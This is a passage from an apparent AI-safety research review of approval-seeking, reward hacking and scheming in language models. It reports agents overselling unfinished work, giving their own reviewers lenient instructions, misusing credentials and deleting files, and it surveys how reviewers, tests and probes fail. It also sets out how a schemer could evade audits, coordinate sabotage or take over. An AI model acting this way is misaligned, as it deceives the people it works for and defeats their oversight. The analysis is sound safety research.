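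Something other than the reward must then decide between them, and in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen suggests it might be simplicity. Every task can strengthen a single goal that applies to all tasks, while only coding tasks strengthen a trick for passing coding tests. A schemer also has a single goal, but it must reason further that a good score is worth having only while it serves that goal. Training never requires this extra step, so that reasoning may fade. Mallen thinks this makes fitness-seeking plausible but far from certain.

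The argument from simplicity is weaker than it looks, because a model that aims for a good score still has to learn how to get one. It has to learn, for example, that one grader prefers long lists and another never runs the program from start to finish. Once learned, this knowledge is just as effective without the aim of scoring well, and the aim helps only in situations this knowledge doesn't cover. Mallen also admits that his model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which he says might be the dominant cause of an AI's motives.

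Fitness-seekers can differ in how much of their future they care about. Reinforcement learning typically strengthens an action according to its return, which adds up the rewards that follow:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward after the action, r₂ is the second, and γ is a number no greater than 1. The smaller γ is, the less later rewards count. If the only reward comes at the end of a job and γ is 1, every action in the job has the same return. A model that optimizes only for the return of its current action then behaves just like one that optimizes for the return of the whole job.

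But if the developer rewards the model's answers to questions about its work separately from the work itself, Mallen would count the two as different episodes. A model that sought reward only in the current episode could then admit that its earlier work was poor without losing any reward it cared about.

### Indifference to truth

In *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt distinguishes the liar, who has to track the truth to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care what is true. Philosophers have since applied the idea to chatbots, most bluntly Hicks, Humphries and Slater in *ChatGPT is bullshit*.

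*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) calls an assertion bullshit when its force depends on the impression it will make rather than on the evidence for it. The paper argues that RLHF produces such assertions because people tend to rate a confident answer above an admission of ignorance. In one of its examples, a commercial chatbot told a user that it was 3:47 pm in Tokyo, then agreed and apologised when the user pointed out that it had no access to the current time.

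DeVilling deliberately makes no claim about what the chatbot believes or intends. That makes the account easy to defend, but it also means the account describes the training rather than the model. If bullshit is whatever comes out of a process that rewards impressions, then habits and reward-seeking both produce it. The account is an alternative to those two explanations only if it includes a claim about the model itself, for example that the model has information about the truth and that its statements don't depend on that information.

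The shop assistants in *Machine Bullshit* are good evidence for this stronger version, since training weakened the link between what they claimed and what they appeared to believe. Greenblatt's agents fit it less well. He found their reports extremely misleading on very hard tasks, yet he says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell an obviously intentional direct lie. The untrue sentence that Opus 4.5 wrote so it could stop working comes close. Regularly misleading people while avoiding plain falsehoods requires some sensitivity to what is false, and a speaker indifferent to the truth would have no reason to avoid falsehoods.

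DeVilling also goes too far in claiming that truth has no effect on the reward. Evaluators catch some errors, and in several experiments models became more accurate when the evaluator could check their claims.

### A system that misleads itself

People engaged in motivated reasoning accept weak evidence for conclusions they want to reach. Greenblatt suspects that something similar happens in the models he used. When he or an AI reviewer pointed out that a dataset didn't follow the instructions, the agent was often very reluctant to remove it and found a justification for keeping it, such as calling it a control. When a reviewer found that work was missing, the agent might say that it was leaving the work for later or that the gap was a documented limitation. Some agents dismissed failed tests as timeouts when the delay was itself a sign that something was wrong. Greenblatt finds it hard to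 tell whether the models believe these excuses.

A language model's own earlier output could mislead it, even if no hidden part of the model represents the truth. The model writes in sequence, and each new piece of text depends on what it has already written. If it writes early on that a slow test is harmless, its later output can build on that claim, and nothing marks the claim as an excuse. Nothing marks it as an excuse for other AIs that read it, either. Greenblatt found that write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that an agent had achieved something when it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for exactly the kind of cheating involved.

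Greenblatt also reports, with less confidence, that agents seem reluctant to run tests that might expose a flaw in their work. Even when he explicitly asked them to check that a program worked from start to finish, they did this surprisingly badly and preferred narrow tests they could expect to pass. By avoiding the more revealing tests, an agent avoids having to lie about the results. But habit would also explain the reluctance if failed tests went with low rewards in training, and Greenblatt thinks the models may also just have poor judgement about testing.

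In their pure forms, the four accounts predict different things:

| Account | On an unfamiliar job | When someone asks about a fault | In written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits | Repeats old tricks, even where they don't help | Answers truthfully unless a habit gets in the way | Rarely mentions the evaluator |
| Aim at reward or approval | Finds tricks that suit the new evaluator | Gives whichever answer should score best | May discuss what the evaluator will accept |
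| Indifference to truth | Sounds confident about everything | Answers without regard to the facts | Doesn't try to check |
| Motivated reasoning | Finds reasons why the easy option is right | Defends the work sincerely | Contains excuses |

### What models admit when asked

When Greenblatt asked, his agents usually admitted to unfinished work and to flaws in their results. In one case, he had AIs build a dataset of questions that each take several steps to answer, but the first version gave away an intermediate answer in the question. When he asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a nicely formatted sample and didn't mention the problem. It pointed the problem out at once when he asked whether there were any issues.

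These answers are hard to reconcile with a model that is indifferent to the truth or sincerely believes its work is fine. They are also evidence against a possibility that Mallen lists and credits to Sam Marks of Anthropic, that the AI wants above all to stop its developers from noticing anything they would fix. They are much weaker evidence against the possibility that the model seeks reward one episode at a time, because such a model might expect an honest answer to a direct question to score well.

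The AI may, though, have examined the data properly only once Greenblatt asked about issues, and learned of the problems only then. He says it isn't clear how far failures of this kind reflect the model's motives rather than its abilities. A question can also hint at the answer. The Tokyo chatbot's apology shows very little because the user had already told it what was wrong. To test whether an AI's admissions are accurate, a researcher would have to ask the same question about jobs it had finished properly and count how often it reported faults that weren't there.

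A model's statements about its motives are even weaker evidence. When Greenblatt asked about the imaginary time limit, Opus 4.5 replied that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He doubts that this reply means much more than the opinion of another AI that had read the record.

He also raises the possibility that the model as a whole has information that the assistant it presents to users doesn't. Anthropic has proposed a view of language models that would allow for this, comparing a model to an author who can write many characters, including the AI assistant. An author can know that a narrator is mistaken. Similarly, a network might carry the information that a job is unfinished while writing an assistant who sincerely reports that it is done. Whether "the AI" knew would then depend on whether the term referred to the network or the assistant.

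### Paying a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more systematic way of asking. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer when asked. The confession lists every explicit or implied instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and then admits it keeps both rewards.

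The researchers tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, which differed from those it had trained on. On average, it broke an instruction and did not confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. Taken literally, this is a share of all its answers, so the proportion of failures it concealed depends on how often it failed. If it failed half the time, it concealed about 9 per cent of its failures, but if it failed a tenth of the time, it concealed 44 per cent.

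In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model reasoned that exact counts were hard to guarantee and decided to approximate. It then printed a word count after every sentence. The third sentence is labelled "(12)" but has 20 words. OpenAI interprets the labels as an attempt to trick the grader, though they could also have begun as an attempt to keep count. Either way, they would reassure an evaluator who didn't count the words. In a later confession, the model reported that it hadn't complied with the word limits.

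In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak AI to judge both the answers and the confessions. As the model learned to exploit this judge, its accuracy rose according to the judge but fell according to a stronger evaluator. Over the same period its confessions became more honest, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures to comply. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can have the information it needs to recognise the errors it makes by optimizing for approval. But the model confesses after it answers, so the experiment doesn't show that it used this information while writing the answer.

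OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier for the model than inventing a coherent false story that satisfies the judge. This is compatible with the argument that looking successful is easier than being successful, because a program can be difficult to fix even when it's easy to report that it doesn't work. Honest reporting is harder on tasks such as writing a long philosophical argument, where the model may not be able to tell whether the work succeeded and so can't report flaws it doesn't recognise.

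OpenAI found that almost all of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. But a model that had convinced itself of something false would look confused too. A confession can show that a model wasn't deceiving itself, but the lack of one doesn't show whether the model deceived itself or made an ordinary error.

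In *Why we are excited about confessions*, a follow-up quoted by Willison (2026), Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI compare a confession to an "anonymous tip line" that a model can use to report itself. The model collects a reward for the report and keeps the reward for the original misbehaviour. They hypothesise that this will teach models to be as honest as possible.

Confessions are weak evidence of a model's motives. A model that cared only about reward would confess if confessions were rewarded, and so would a model that had merely learned to write accurate reports when asked. OpenAI's results bear on what the model can recognise about its own work, and both explanations are consistent with it recognising a good deal.

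### Learning to bluff without mentioning it

A model that aims for its evaluator's approval might discuss the evaluator in its written reasoning. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Caleb Biddulph and Micah Carroll studied how often models do this, using three artificial tasks with exploitable rewards.

In one of them, Word Chain, the model builds a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a common phrase. "Rock", "roll", "dice" works because of "rock and roll" and "roll the dice". The model also has to criticise its own phrases for an AI grader, which may reject a link if the model mentions a weakness. Training therefore teaches the model to insist that its phrases are common even when they aren't. In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, Biddulph wrote that he chose this kind of bluff because models usually don't mention it in their reasoning.

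In an earlier version of the Word Chain task, the researchers asked the model to assess its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye". Even before any training on the task, the model often wrote no criticism at all, so they told it to list as many reasons as possible that each phrase might be invalid. The model was evidently already somewhat reluctant to find fault with its own work, and training on the task strengthened that reluctance.

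In another task, simulated users asked about mistaken or speculative ideas. Some had a history of following AI advice uncritically, while others were sceptical, and the reward favoured agreeing with the trusting ones. Williams and colleagues had already shown that a model can learn which users to mislead. Biddulph and Carroll wanted to know whether the model would state that policy.

Biddulph and Carroll compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a method in which an AI repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions to increase its reward. The second method leaves the model itself unchanged, so anything learned has to appear in the instructions. They report that these instructions described the exploits in highly interpretable language. For the task with the trusting users, the model had explicit instructions to validate the suspicions of people who relied on blind trust and to debunk those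 of people who checked their facts.

The models trained with reinforcement learning were less open. Their reasoning sometimes included statements that they didn't really believe the user's idea. It very rarely included any mention that they treated trusting users differently, and those mentions were much less clear than the written instructions. One would expect this from a habit, since a habit can depend on the kind of user without the model ever describing it.

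But a model that doesn't mention reward in its written reasoning may still be aiming at it. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that require no written reasoning, and Mallen points out that a fitness-seeker can store most of its reasoning instead of working out its strategy afresh for every action. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes another possibility, called implicit reward hacking, in which a model writes out plausible but invented reasoning that masks the exploit. The model in Word Chain may have been hiding something or may have had nothing to write down.

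Models in a study of persuasion did something close to the opposite, stating a rule in their reasoning and then breaking it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to persuade, rewarding them only for the outcome. Before this training, giving the models definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics reduced the unacceptable ones by 6.2 per cent in the smaller model and 13.8 per cent in the larger. As training continued, the models quickly went back to the unacceptable tactics, though their reasoning still showed that they knew the instructions prohibited them.

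Repeating a rule from the instructions takes little understanding, so it isn't strong evidence that the models planned to break the rule. But it makes self-deception a less likely explanation in this case, because reward for the outcome was enough to make the models use the tactics without persuading themselves that the tactics were allowed.

### Habit or goal

A model has a coherent goal if it pursues the same end in unfamiliar settings, finds means that it didn't learn in training, and gives up other things it would normally pursue. Similarly, a driver who wants to get to the office finds another way when the road is closed, and may accept a longer journey, while a driver acting out of habit turns left at the usual corner even on a day off.

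Greenblatt's observations only partly meet this standard. He saw the same tendency to oversell in several kinds of work, including research, programming and computer security, and he describes it as relatively general. But developers train models to do all of these kinds of work, so they are not very unfamiliar.

The best evidence that models find new ways to look good to evaluators comes from agents that launch their own reviewers. Greenblatt found that these agents sometimes gave the reviewers instructions that led to much less serious or critical reviews. He tentatively thinks this extends a general tendency to play down problems and is not a separate behaviour. It looks more like pursuit of a goal than most of the other behaviour does, but an agent that habitually describes its work in flattering terms would also write instructions that lead to lenient reviews.

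The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues studied also changed its method when it stopped lying and began talking users out of booking. But this happened over further rounds of training, so the new method may have come from the selection process rather than the model's own problem-solving. A model that changed its method within a single job, when the usual one stopped working, would be stronger evidence of a goal.

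Greenblatt notes that agents facing difficult tasks sometimes use passwords or keys they shouldn't, delete files or cross security boundaries to succeed. These actions put success ahead of other things a well-behaved model would respect, but they serve real success as much as the appearance of it. The same models also typically give up the appearance of success as soon as a person asks whether they followed the instructions, which would be strange if their main goal were to appear successful.

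Overall, the evidence points to a collection of habits, some of them fairly general, that convenient reasoning helps to sustain. Models often identify the problem when asked, which counts against complete indifference to truth or complete self-deception. There is also little evidence of a single lasting aim to deceive people. The evidence can't yet distinguish a set of habits from a short-sighted pursuit of reward that relies on the same habits in familiar situations.

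The cause may also differ between models. Greenblatt's detailed observations cover Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the mix of causes may have shifted since. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen calls the misalignment of current models "still somewhat incoherent" but says it increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. A mixture of causes is more likely than any single one. Mallen, for example, describes an AI that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe, through training, that users want whatever gets rewarded. It would behave much like a reward-seeker while also deceiving itself.

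Mallen proposes an "honest test" to reveal a reward-seeker. The developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training inside an isolated system. An AI that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers may then decide not to release it. An AI that wants to stay in use would refuse, and so would a schemer. An AI acting on habits learned from coding jobs and progress reports would have no particular reason to take the offer.

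It is difficult to make the AI believe the offer. It might reasonably suspect that the developers will step in as soon as it misbehaves and train it not to do so again. If they do train it on the results, a reward-seeker may learn only that such offers are dishonest.

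## Which checks catch it, compared with error and scheming

An honest offer might tell developers something about a model's motives, but someone who has to approve the model's work mostly needs to know whether the work is good. They can ask the model, get other opinions, spend longer on the work, run new tests, or try to read the model's internal activity. A scheming model may adapt its work to any of these checks, whereas ordinary errors aren't tailored to get past them. Approval-optimized output is adapted only to the checks that affected the model's reward, so a new check should work better the less it resembles those checks.

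### Asking the model

Asking the model about its work takes almost no effort, and it is the check that best distinguishes approval-optimized output from scheming. Greenblatt's agents usually admitted to unfinished work when he asked, and OpenAI's model confessed to nearly all the failures it had learned to get past a weak judge. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, a study of coding agents by Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), the agents' own accounts revealed 19 of 24 planted omissions. A schemer would have a reason to lie, because it could lose the access it wanted by answering honestly.

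Asking the model about its output works less well for many ordinary errors. A model that has confused two people with the same surname may not be able to tell that anything is wrong, so it is likely to repeat the mistake when asked.

The answer can also depend on who asks. Greenblatt found that agents responded much better when a human user hinted that something was missing than when an AI reviewer said so directly, which often produced excuses. A company that automates the question may therefore get worse answers than an employee who asks it personally. A user who is happy with a convincing report has little reason to ask.

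### A second reviewer

Reviewers miss a lot even when nobody has optimized the work to get past them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted into a paper.

AI reviewers have a similar problem with code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models the same 90 patches (proposed code changes) to review. AI agents had written the patches for Django, a widely used web framework, and all 90 passed the usual tests. The researchers judged 55 of them wrong, using stricter tests and their own checks. The models could read the whole project and write and run their own tests.

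The three models accepted between 65 and 78 per cent of the wrong patches at the lowest effort setting, and between 45 and 51 per cent at the highest setting in the study. Over all 810 reviews, they rejected 41 per cent of the wrong patches and 9 per cent of the correct ones. Shen and colleagues found that about a sixth of the Django patches that pass the usual tests are wrong. At that rate, a reviewer like this would modestly reduce the share of wrong patches, from about 17 per cent of those it receives to about 11 per cent of those it accepts.

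The reviewers may have done better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the failing test checks, so accepting those patches may have been reasonable. The study also can't show how the errors arose. Every patch had already passed one set of tests, so the wrong ones would look convincing whether or not training had favoured them.

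A reviewer also needs to see the right evidence. Guo and colleagues studied 154 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to fix reported software problems. Of these, 101 failed the official tests, and in 76 of the failures the agent had left something out. In one case, the agent had to make a function reject any value other than True or False. It added a sensible-looking check and a test for the new behaviour. But Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the function still accepted 1, a mistake a human programmer could easily make.

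A small AI reviewer that saw only the patches accepted all nine omissions in one group. Adding the agent's full work record didn't solve the problem for any of the six reviewers. The researchers then organised the evidence and listed things that might be missing, without checking whether they were. With this list, GPT-4.1 caught 91 per cent of the defective attempts but also rejected 86 per cent of the acceptable ones, so its verdict was a poor guide to whether an attempt was defective.

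Greenblatt's reviewers also had to deal with the agents' persuasive accounts of their own work, which don't accompany an ordinary bug. On fairly simple jobs, a separate AI gave him a reasonable picture if he told it to be critical and not to trust the existing write-ups. On harder jobs, reviewers usually noticed cheating but often understated how bad it was and overstated what the agent had achieved. They were much more likely to miss cheating if he hadn't told them to look for it and what kind to expect. Their ratings were also a surprisingly poor guide to progress, partly because the runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.

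Greenblatt then designed instructions and extra checks for the specific faults he saw. He estimates that these resolved one aspect of the problem by about 80 per cent and a related one by about 50 per cent. Designing them took his own judgement, and he thinks a general-purpose version would have worked less well. He also points out that noticing bad work does not by itself produce good work.

Other research supports telling reviewers to look for errors, up to a point. *FLAWS* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Liu and Shah in which language models found flaws poorly when asked to review a whole paper, but did better when told specifically to find errors. But a reviewer can find a problem and still approve the work. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write research papers with invented results and three other OpenAI models review them. They set the pass mark so that the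 reviewers would accept roughly a third of real papers, about the same rate as a leading conference. The most successful kind of fabricated paper passed 67 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent with a more lenient pass mark.

The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and then gave it a passing score. Jiang and colleagues tested them on a mixture of real and fabricated papers. When a check for fabrication was added, the reviewers raised concerns more often (86 per cent, up from 57) but also accepted more papers (44 per cent, up from 28). An organisation that uses such reviewers would do better to let a serious concern block approval than to rely on the overall score.

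Since GPT-5 was following instructions to fabricate, these papers are closer to what a schemer might submit than to approval-optimized work. But a schemer might fool reviewers more often, because GPT-5 had no goal of its own and no information about the reviewers. A current reviewer with access to the data might also catch more of the fabrication, since the reviewers here were 2025 models that read each paper once and couldn't run experiments.

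None of these studies gave the same reviewers matched sets of ordinary and approval-optimized errors. The closest comparison is the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which people accepted more wrong answers to the same questions after the models went through RLHF. This supports the idea that a second reviewer catches approval-optimized errors less often than ordinary ones, though how the researchers trained the models is disputed.

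### Several reviewers

Suppose three reviewers each miss 30 per cent of flaws. If their misses are independent, the chance that a flaw gets past all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent.

Now suppose that 25 per cent of flaws lie in a blind spot that all three reviewers share. Each reviewer still misses 30 per cent overall, so each misses one in fifteen of the flaws outside it. Almost none of those get past all three reviewers, but everything in the blind spot does, so about 25 per cent of all flaws survive. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each has the same 30 per cent miss rate in both cases.

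Real AI judges are much closer to the second case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each was wrong about a third of the time, measured against the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time. Kohli found that item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the problem.

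A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. The errors of Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

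More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Each judge was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models raised the effective number of independent judges, but on this test the larger panel's majority verdict was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models.

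If the three reviewers in the example had a correlation of 0.56 and a shared blind spot caused it, all three would miss about 20 per cent of flaws. This makes the example plausible, though Hossain and colleagues measured that correlation on a different task and with more accurate judges.

Extra reviewers therefore help with ordinary errors, but much less than you would expect from their number. They should help even less with approval-optimized errors, because training concentrates those in the blind spot that reviewers share.

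### When a check becomes part of training

If developers train a model for one round on only the outputs that one of these three reviewers approves, the share of flaws in the blind spot rises from a quarter to five sixths. The reviewer then misses 84 per cent of flaws instead of 30.

A second reviewer kept out of training still catches 70 per cent of flaws if its misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's. If it shares the first reviewer's blind spot, however, it also misses 84 per cent. Keeping a check out of training therefore preserves its value only to the extent that its weaknesses differ from those of the checks used in training.

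In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained models on the verdicts of small AI judges, then had a much larger held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, score the results. All the models eventually earned very high scores from their own judges, and only the scores from gpt-oss-120b revealed that they got worse as training continued. Models whose judges reasoned before giving a verdict reached a higher peak and declined less, while those whose judges didn't reason first ended up with very low scores from gpt-oss-120b.

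Selection can have a similar effect without training. Greenblatt sometimes had a system of agents review its own project periodically and use the reviews to decide what to work on. He noticed that other AI reviewers then judged the project's quality somewhat less accurately, even though their review process was different. His explanation is that the agents had in effect optimized the project to pass one kind of review, and that this carried over to the other kind.

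Developers have to choose between training on a check and keeping it out of training, where it can reveal bad work but can't directly teach the model to do better. Repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes a held-out check also selects for models that pass, though far more slowly than training does.

Holding a check back protects less against a schemer than against approval-optimized output, which can adapt to a check only through selection. A schemer could read about the check in a published paper and prepare for it.

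### More time and new tests

More time may not help if evaluators use it to repeat the same kind of check, and evaluators who are certain an answer is right may see no reason to look again. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators on the reading task were more often fully confident in wrong arguments after RLHF. Evaluators on the programming task more often reported 75 per cent confidence in wrong programs, and Wen and colleagues suggest they knew the problems were hard. These results are preliminary.

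Extra effort helped the reviewers in the study by Shen and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67 per cent of wrong patches at low effort and 45 per cent at high effort, and most rejections named the defect that the stricter test had found. But this improvement depends partly on the 32 disputed patches. Without them, Shen and colleagues could not establish that more effort reduced the acceptance of wrong patches for any of the three models.

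New tests are more promising because they can check behaviour that had no effect on the model's reward. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests still failed the full set. Shen and colleagues counted 14,446 patches, written by 39 agents, that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Stricter tests rejected 18.6 per cent of them. A test can expose a bug whether a slip or training on approval caused it.

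Good new tests are hard to produce, though. Guo and colleagues gave six AI reviewers the official test results for 122 attempts, and five of them caught more defects and wrongly rejected fewer acceptable attempts. The same tests decided which attempts were correct, so the reviewers nearly had the answers, yet only two judged every attempt correctly.

Users don't normally have official tests, so the researchers also had an AI write new ones. They kept a test only if it failed on the original code, to make sure it checked something the patch was supposed to add. When neither these tests nor an automatic analysis of the code settled the matter, an AI reviewer decided. This procedure caught 76 per cent of GPT-5.4's defective patches but also rejected 66 per cent of its acceptable ones. Most of the wrong rejections came from cases the reviewer decided, so the shortage of decisive tests was a bigger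 problem than flaws in the tests.

New tests catch a schemer only if it fails to anticipate them. For example, it could write code that misbehaves only under a rare condition, and a tester who didn't know the condition would probably see the code work perfectly.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model works, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that looks for a pattern in these numbers, such as one that tends to accompany false statements. Probes are attractive because they don't rely on anything the model writes.

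Wen and colleagues tested a probing method that had worked very well on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. The method compares the model's activations on two short exchanges, one in which an assistant says it is a helpful AI and one in which it says it isn't. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and the probe scores a new output by how far its activations lie in that direction.

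Researchers usually measure such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen flawed output a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent, and a perfect detector reaches 100. The method reached 99.3 per cent on the sleeper agent. On the models trained with RLHF, it did little better than guessing, even though Wen and colleagues had replaced the simple direction with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result.

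One possible reason is that the sleeper agent has two modes, and the probe can detect which one it is in. Training on approval needn't create a separate mode for bad work, since the same habits can produce both good and bad answers. If so, success in catching planted misbehaviour is weak evidence that a check will catch convincing errors.

The dispute over the training set-up affects this result too. Chandna and colleagues showed that the model in the reading task usually saw too little of the story to work out the answer. A model that is guessing has no information about whether its guess is right, so a probe would have nothing to find. This objection is weaker for the programming model, which usually had the whole problem description. But the experiment covers only one family of probes on small models, so it doesn't show that activations never reveal convincing errors.

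Later research suggests that probes can sometimes catch this kind of output. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a study of models trained on automatically checkable rewards. A probe built for the same kind of task and refitted to the trained model could still tell code that exploited the reward from honest code. General deception probes did much worse. *Honesty Is a Race* also cites earlier findings that activations can reveal the truth when a model makes a false statement without being told to lie, so probes may also catch some ordinary errors.

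*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) suggests why a general probe might fail. If researchers train a probe only on examples in which the model answers honestly, the true answer and the model's answer are always the same, so the probe may learn to detect what the model is about to say rather than what is true. Such a probe mistakes the model's false answers for true ones, and in these experiments its AUROC on false answers was near zero. Adding deceptive examples to the training data raised the AUROC to 100 per cent, even on a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely every time.

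This experiment used an artificial task with two possible answers, so a probe may not do as well on a long report. The experiment also can't fully explain Wen and colleagues' result, because a probe that reverses every answer should score near 0 and theirs scored near 50. But it does show that a failed probe isn't proof that the information is missing.

Probes may also be an exception to the rule that checks lose their value when used in training. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a finding that a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable even when its score was used in training, as long as no gradient passed through the probe. The training algorithm uses gradients to work out how to change each of the model's internal numbers to improve the score. If a gradient passes through the probe, the algorithm can directly change the activations that the probe reads. Without that gradient, training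 can only favour outputs that happened to score well, which seems to disturb the probe much less.

It is unclear how well probes would work on a real schemer, since nobody has a confirmed one to test. A schemer must keep track of the truth to hide it, which should give a probe something to detect. But it might learn to keep its activations from revealing that it is scheming.

### What a schemer would add

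A schemer can plan around a check it has never encountered. If the online shop hired a security firm to inspect its refund program, a scheming AI that found out could hand in clean code until the inspection was over. Selection can't prepare a model for a particular inspection that wasn't part of its training. The closest behaviour to such planning that Greenblatt saw was agents giving their own reviewers lenient instructions, which may be just a habit.

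A schemer can also behave well whenever it thinks someone is watching. Suppose a model has a habit that spoils 10 per cent of its jobs, and auditors examine 50 random jobs closely enough to recognise the fault. They have a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one spoiled job. If a schemer sabotages one job in 10,000, the same audit has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding any sabotage, and less if the schemer can tell which jobs the auditors will examine.

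Approval-optimized behaviour can also depend on the audience. The assistant that Williams and colleagues trained misled only the 2 per cent of users who were vulnerable. A random sample of 50 conversations would include none of them about 36 per cent of the time, so auditors would need to look for these users deliberately.

Finally, schemers can coordinate. If a developer uses copies of a scheming model to review its work, the copies might all approve the same sabotage. Greenblatt's AIs often failed to report one another's cheating, but they usually found it when he told them exactly what to look for. If they had been working together to hide the cheating, they would have avoided revealing it even then.

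These differences make approval-optimized output easier to catch than scheming when a good independent check exists. But on a research question that experts can't agree on, there may be no decisive test, and every reviewer may share the same blind spot. If the model can't recognise the flaw either, asking it won't help, and a convincing error could go undetected for as long as a schemer's sabotage.

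In the table, "evidence" marks entries supported by an experiment or documented experience, and "argument" marks entries supported only by reasoning. The evidence about scheming comes from models that researchers trained or instructed to misbehave.

| Check | Ordinary error | Approval-optimized output that is wrong | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Works if the model can recognise the mistake (evidence) | Often works (evidence) | Fails, because the model has a reason to lie (argument) |
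| Second reviewer | Catches some errors and misses many (evidence) | Catches some, but persuasive write-ups sway the reviewer (evidence) | Often approves fabricated work (evidence), and a schemer could plan around the reviewer (argument) |
| Several reviewers | Help less than their number suggests (evidence) | Help little if training has moved errors into a shared blind spot (argument) | Help little if the reviewers coordinate (argument) |
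| More time or new tests | Good tests help, but are hard to produce (evidence) | Help if they check something training did not reward (evidence) | Help only if the schemer doesn't anticipate them (argument) |
| Reading internal activity | Sometimes works (evidence) | Mixed results, better with probes built for the task (evidence) | Works very well on some planted misbehaviour (evidence), but may fail on a schemer that hides the signal (argument) |

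## How approval-seeking could develop into scheming

Asking a model directly often exposes output optimized for approval, but this would stop working if the model became a schemer. Researchers have described three ways this could happen, even if the model starts without any hidden goal. If rewards came later, a model could learn to protect its apparent success for longer. Developers who discard models that visibly cheat could be left with models that cheat only in training. Or a model that learns to cheat on its tasks could start to misbehave in general.

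### Later rewards and longer plans

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on human feedback across a huge range of tasks. She assumes that Magma keeps building stronger models, even once they could overpower humanity, and that this kind of training keeps working until Alex can do frontier science by itself. She also assumes that Magma takes only basic precautions, enough to make Alex behave well from day to day as far as anyone can tell. If all three assumptions hold, she thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not. She is exploring what would happen if companies were this reckless, not predicting that they will be.

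In Cotra's scenario, a company called Magma trains a model, Alex, which learns that it is in training and learns a lot about the people who rate it. When the raters are wrong and Alex knows it, the answer they already believe scores best. Cotra calls Alex's strategy of giving such answers "playing the training game". Her example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would have scored better by keeping quiet about heliocentrism. More careful evaluators would only change which deceptions raise Alex's score. Even if Magma removed every situation in which deceiving people raises the score, honesty would only score as well as playing the training game.

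While Alex is in the laboratory, this does limited damage. After its release, copies of Alex do research faster than anyone can follow, and people can judge them only by crude signs such as rising profits. At some point, seizing whatever records the score and stopping people from taking it back becomes a surer way to get a high score than pleasing the evaluators. Magma can't remove the temptation by always giving full marks, because then Alex would learn nothing from the training. And if Magma catches a failed attempt and punishes it, Alex may learn to wait until an attempt will succeed.

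The weakest step in the argument is the one from scoring well in training to caring about the score indefinitely. A model that wants a good rating for today's task has no obvious reason to care about next year's rating. Cotra answers that almost any other motive would also be easier to satisfy without human control. But this answer applies only to a model with ambitious, lasting motives, and most of the evidence on current models suggests they have a collection of habits instead.

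Greenblatt's Redwood Research post, in an appendix written mostly by Alex Mallen, suggests how training could supply the missing step. Companies will probably start training models on the real work they do for users, partly to stop the models from overselling it. Rewards would then depend on what happens over weeks or months, including whether anyone notices that a model cheated.

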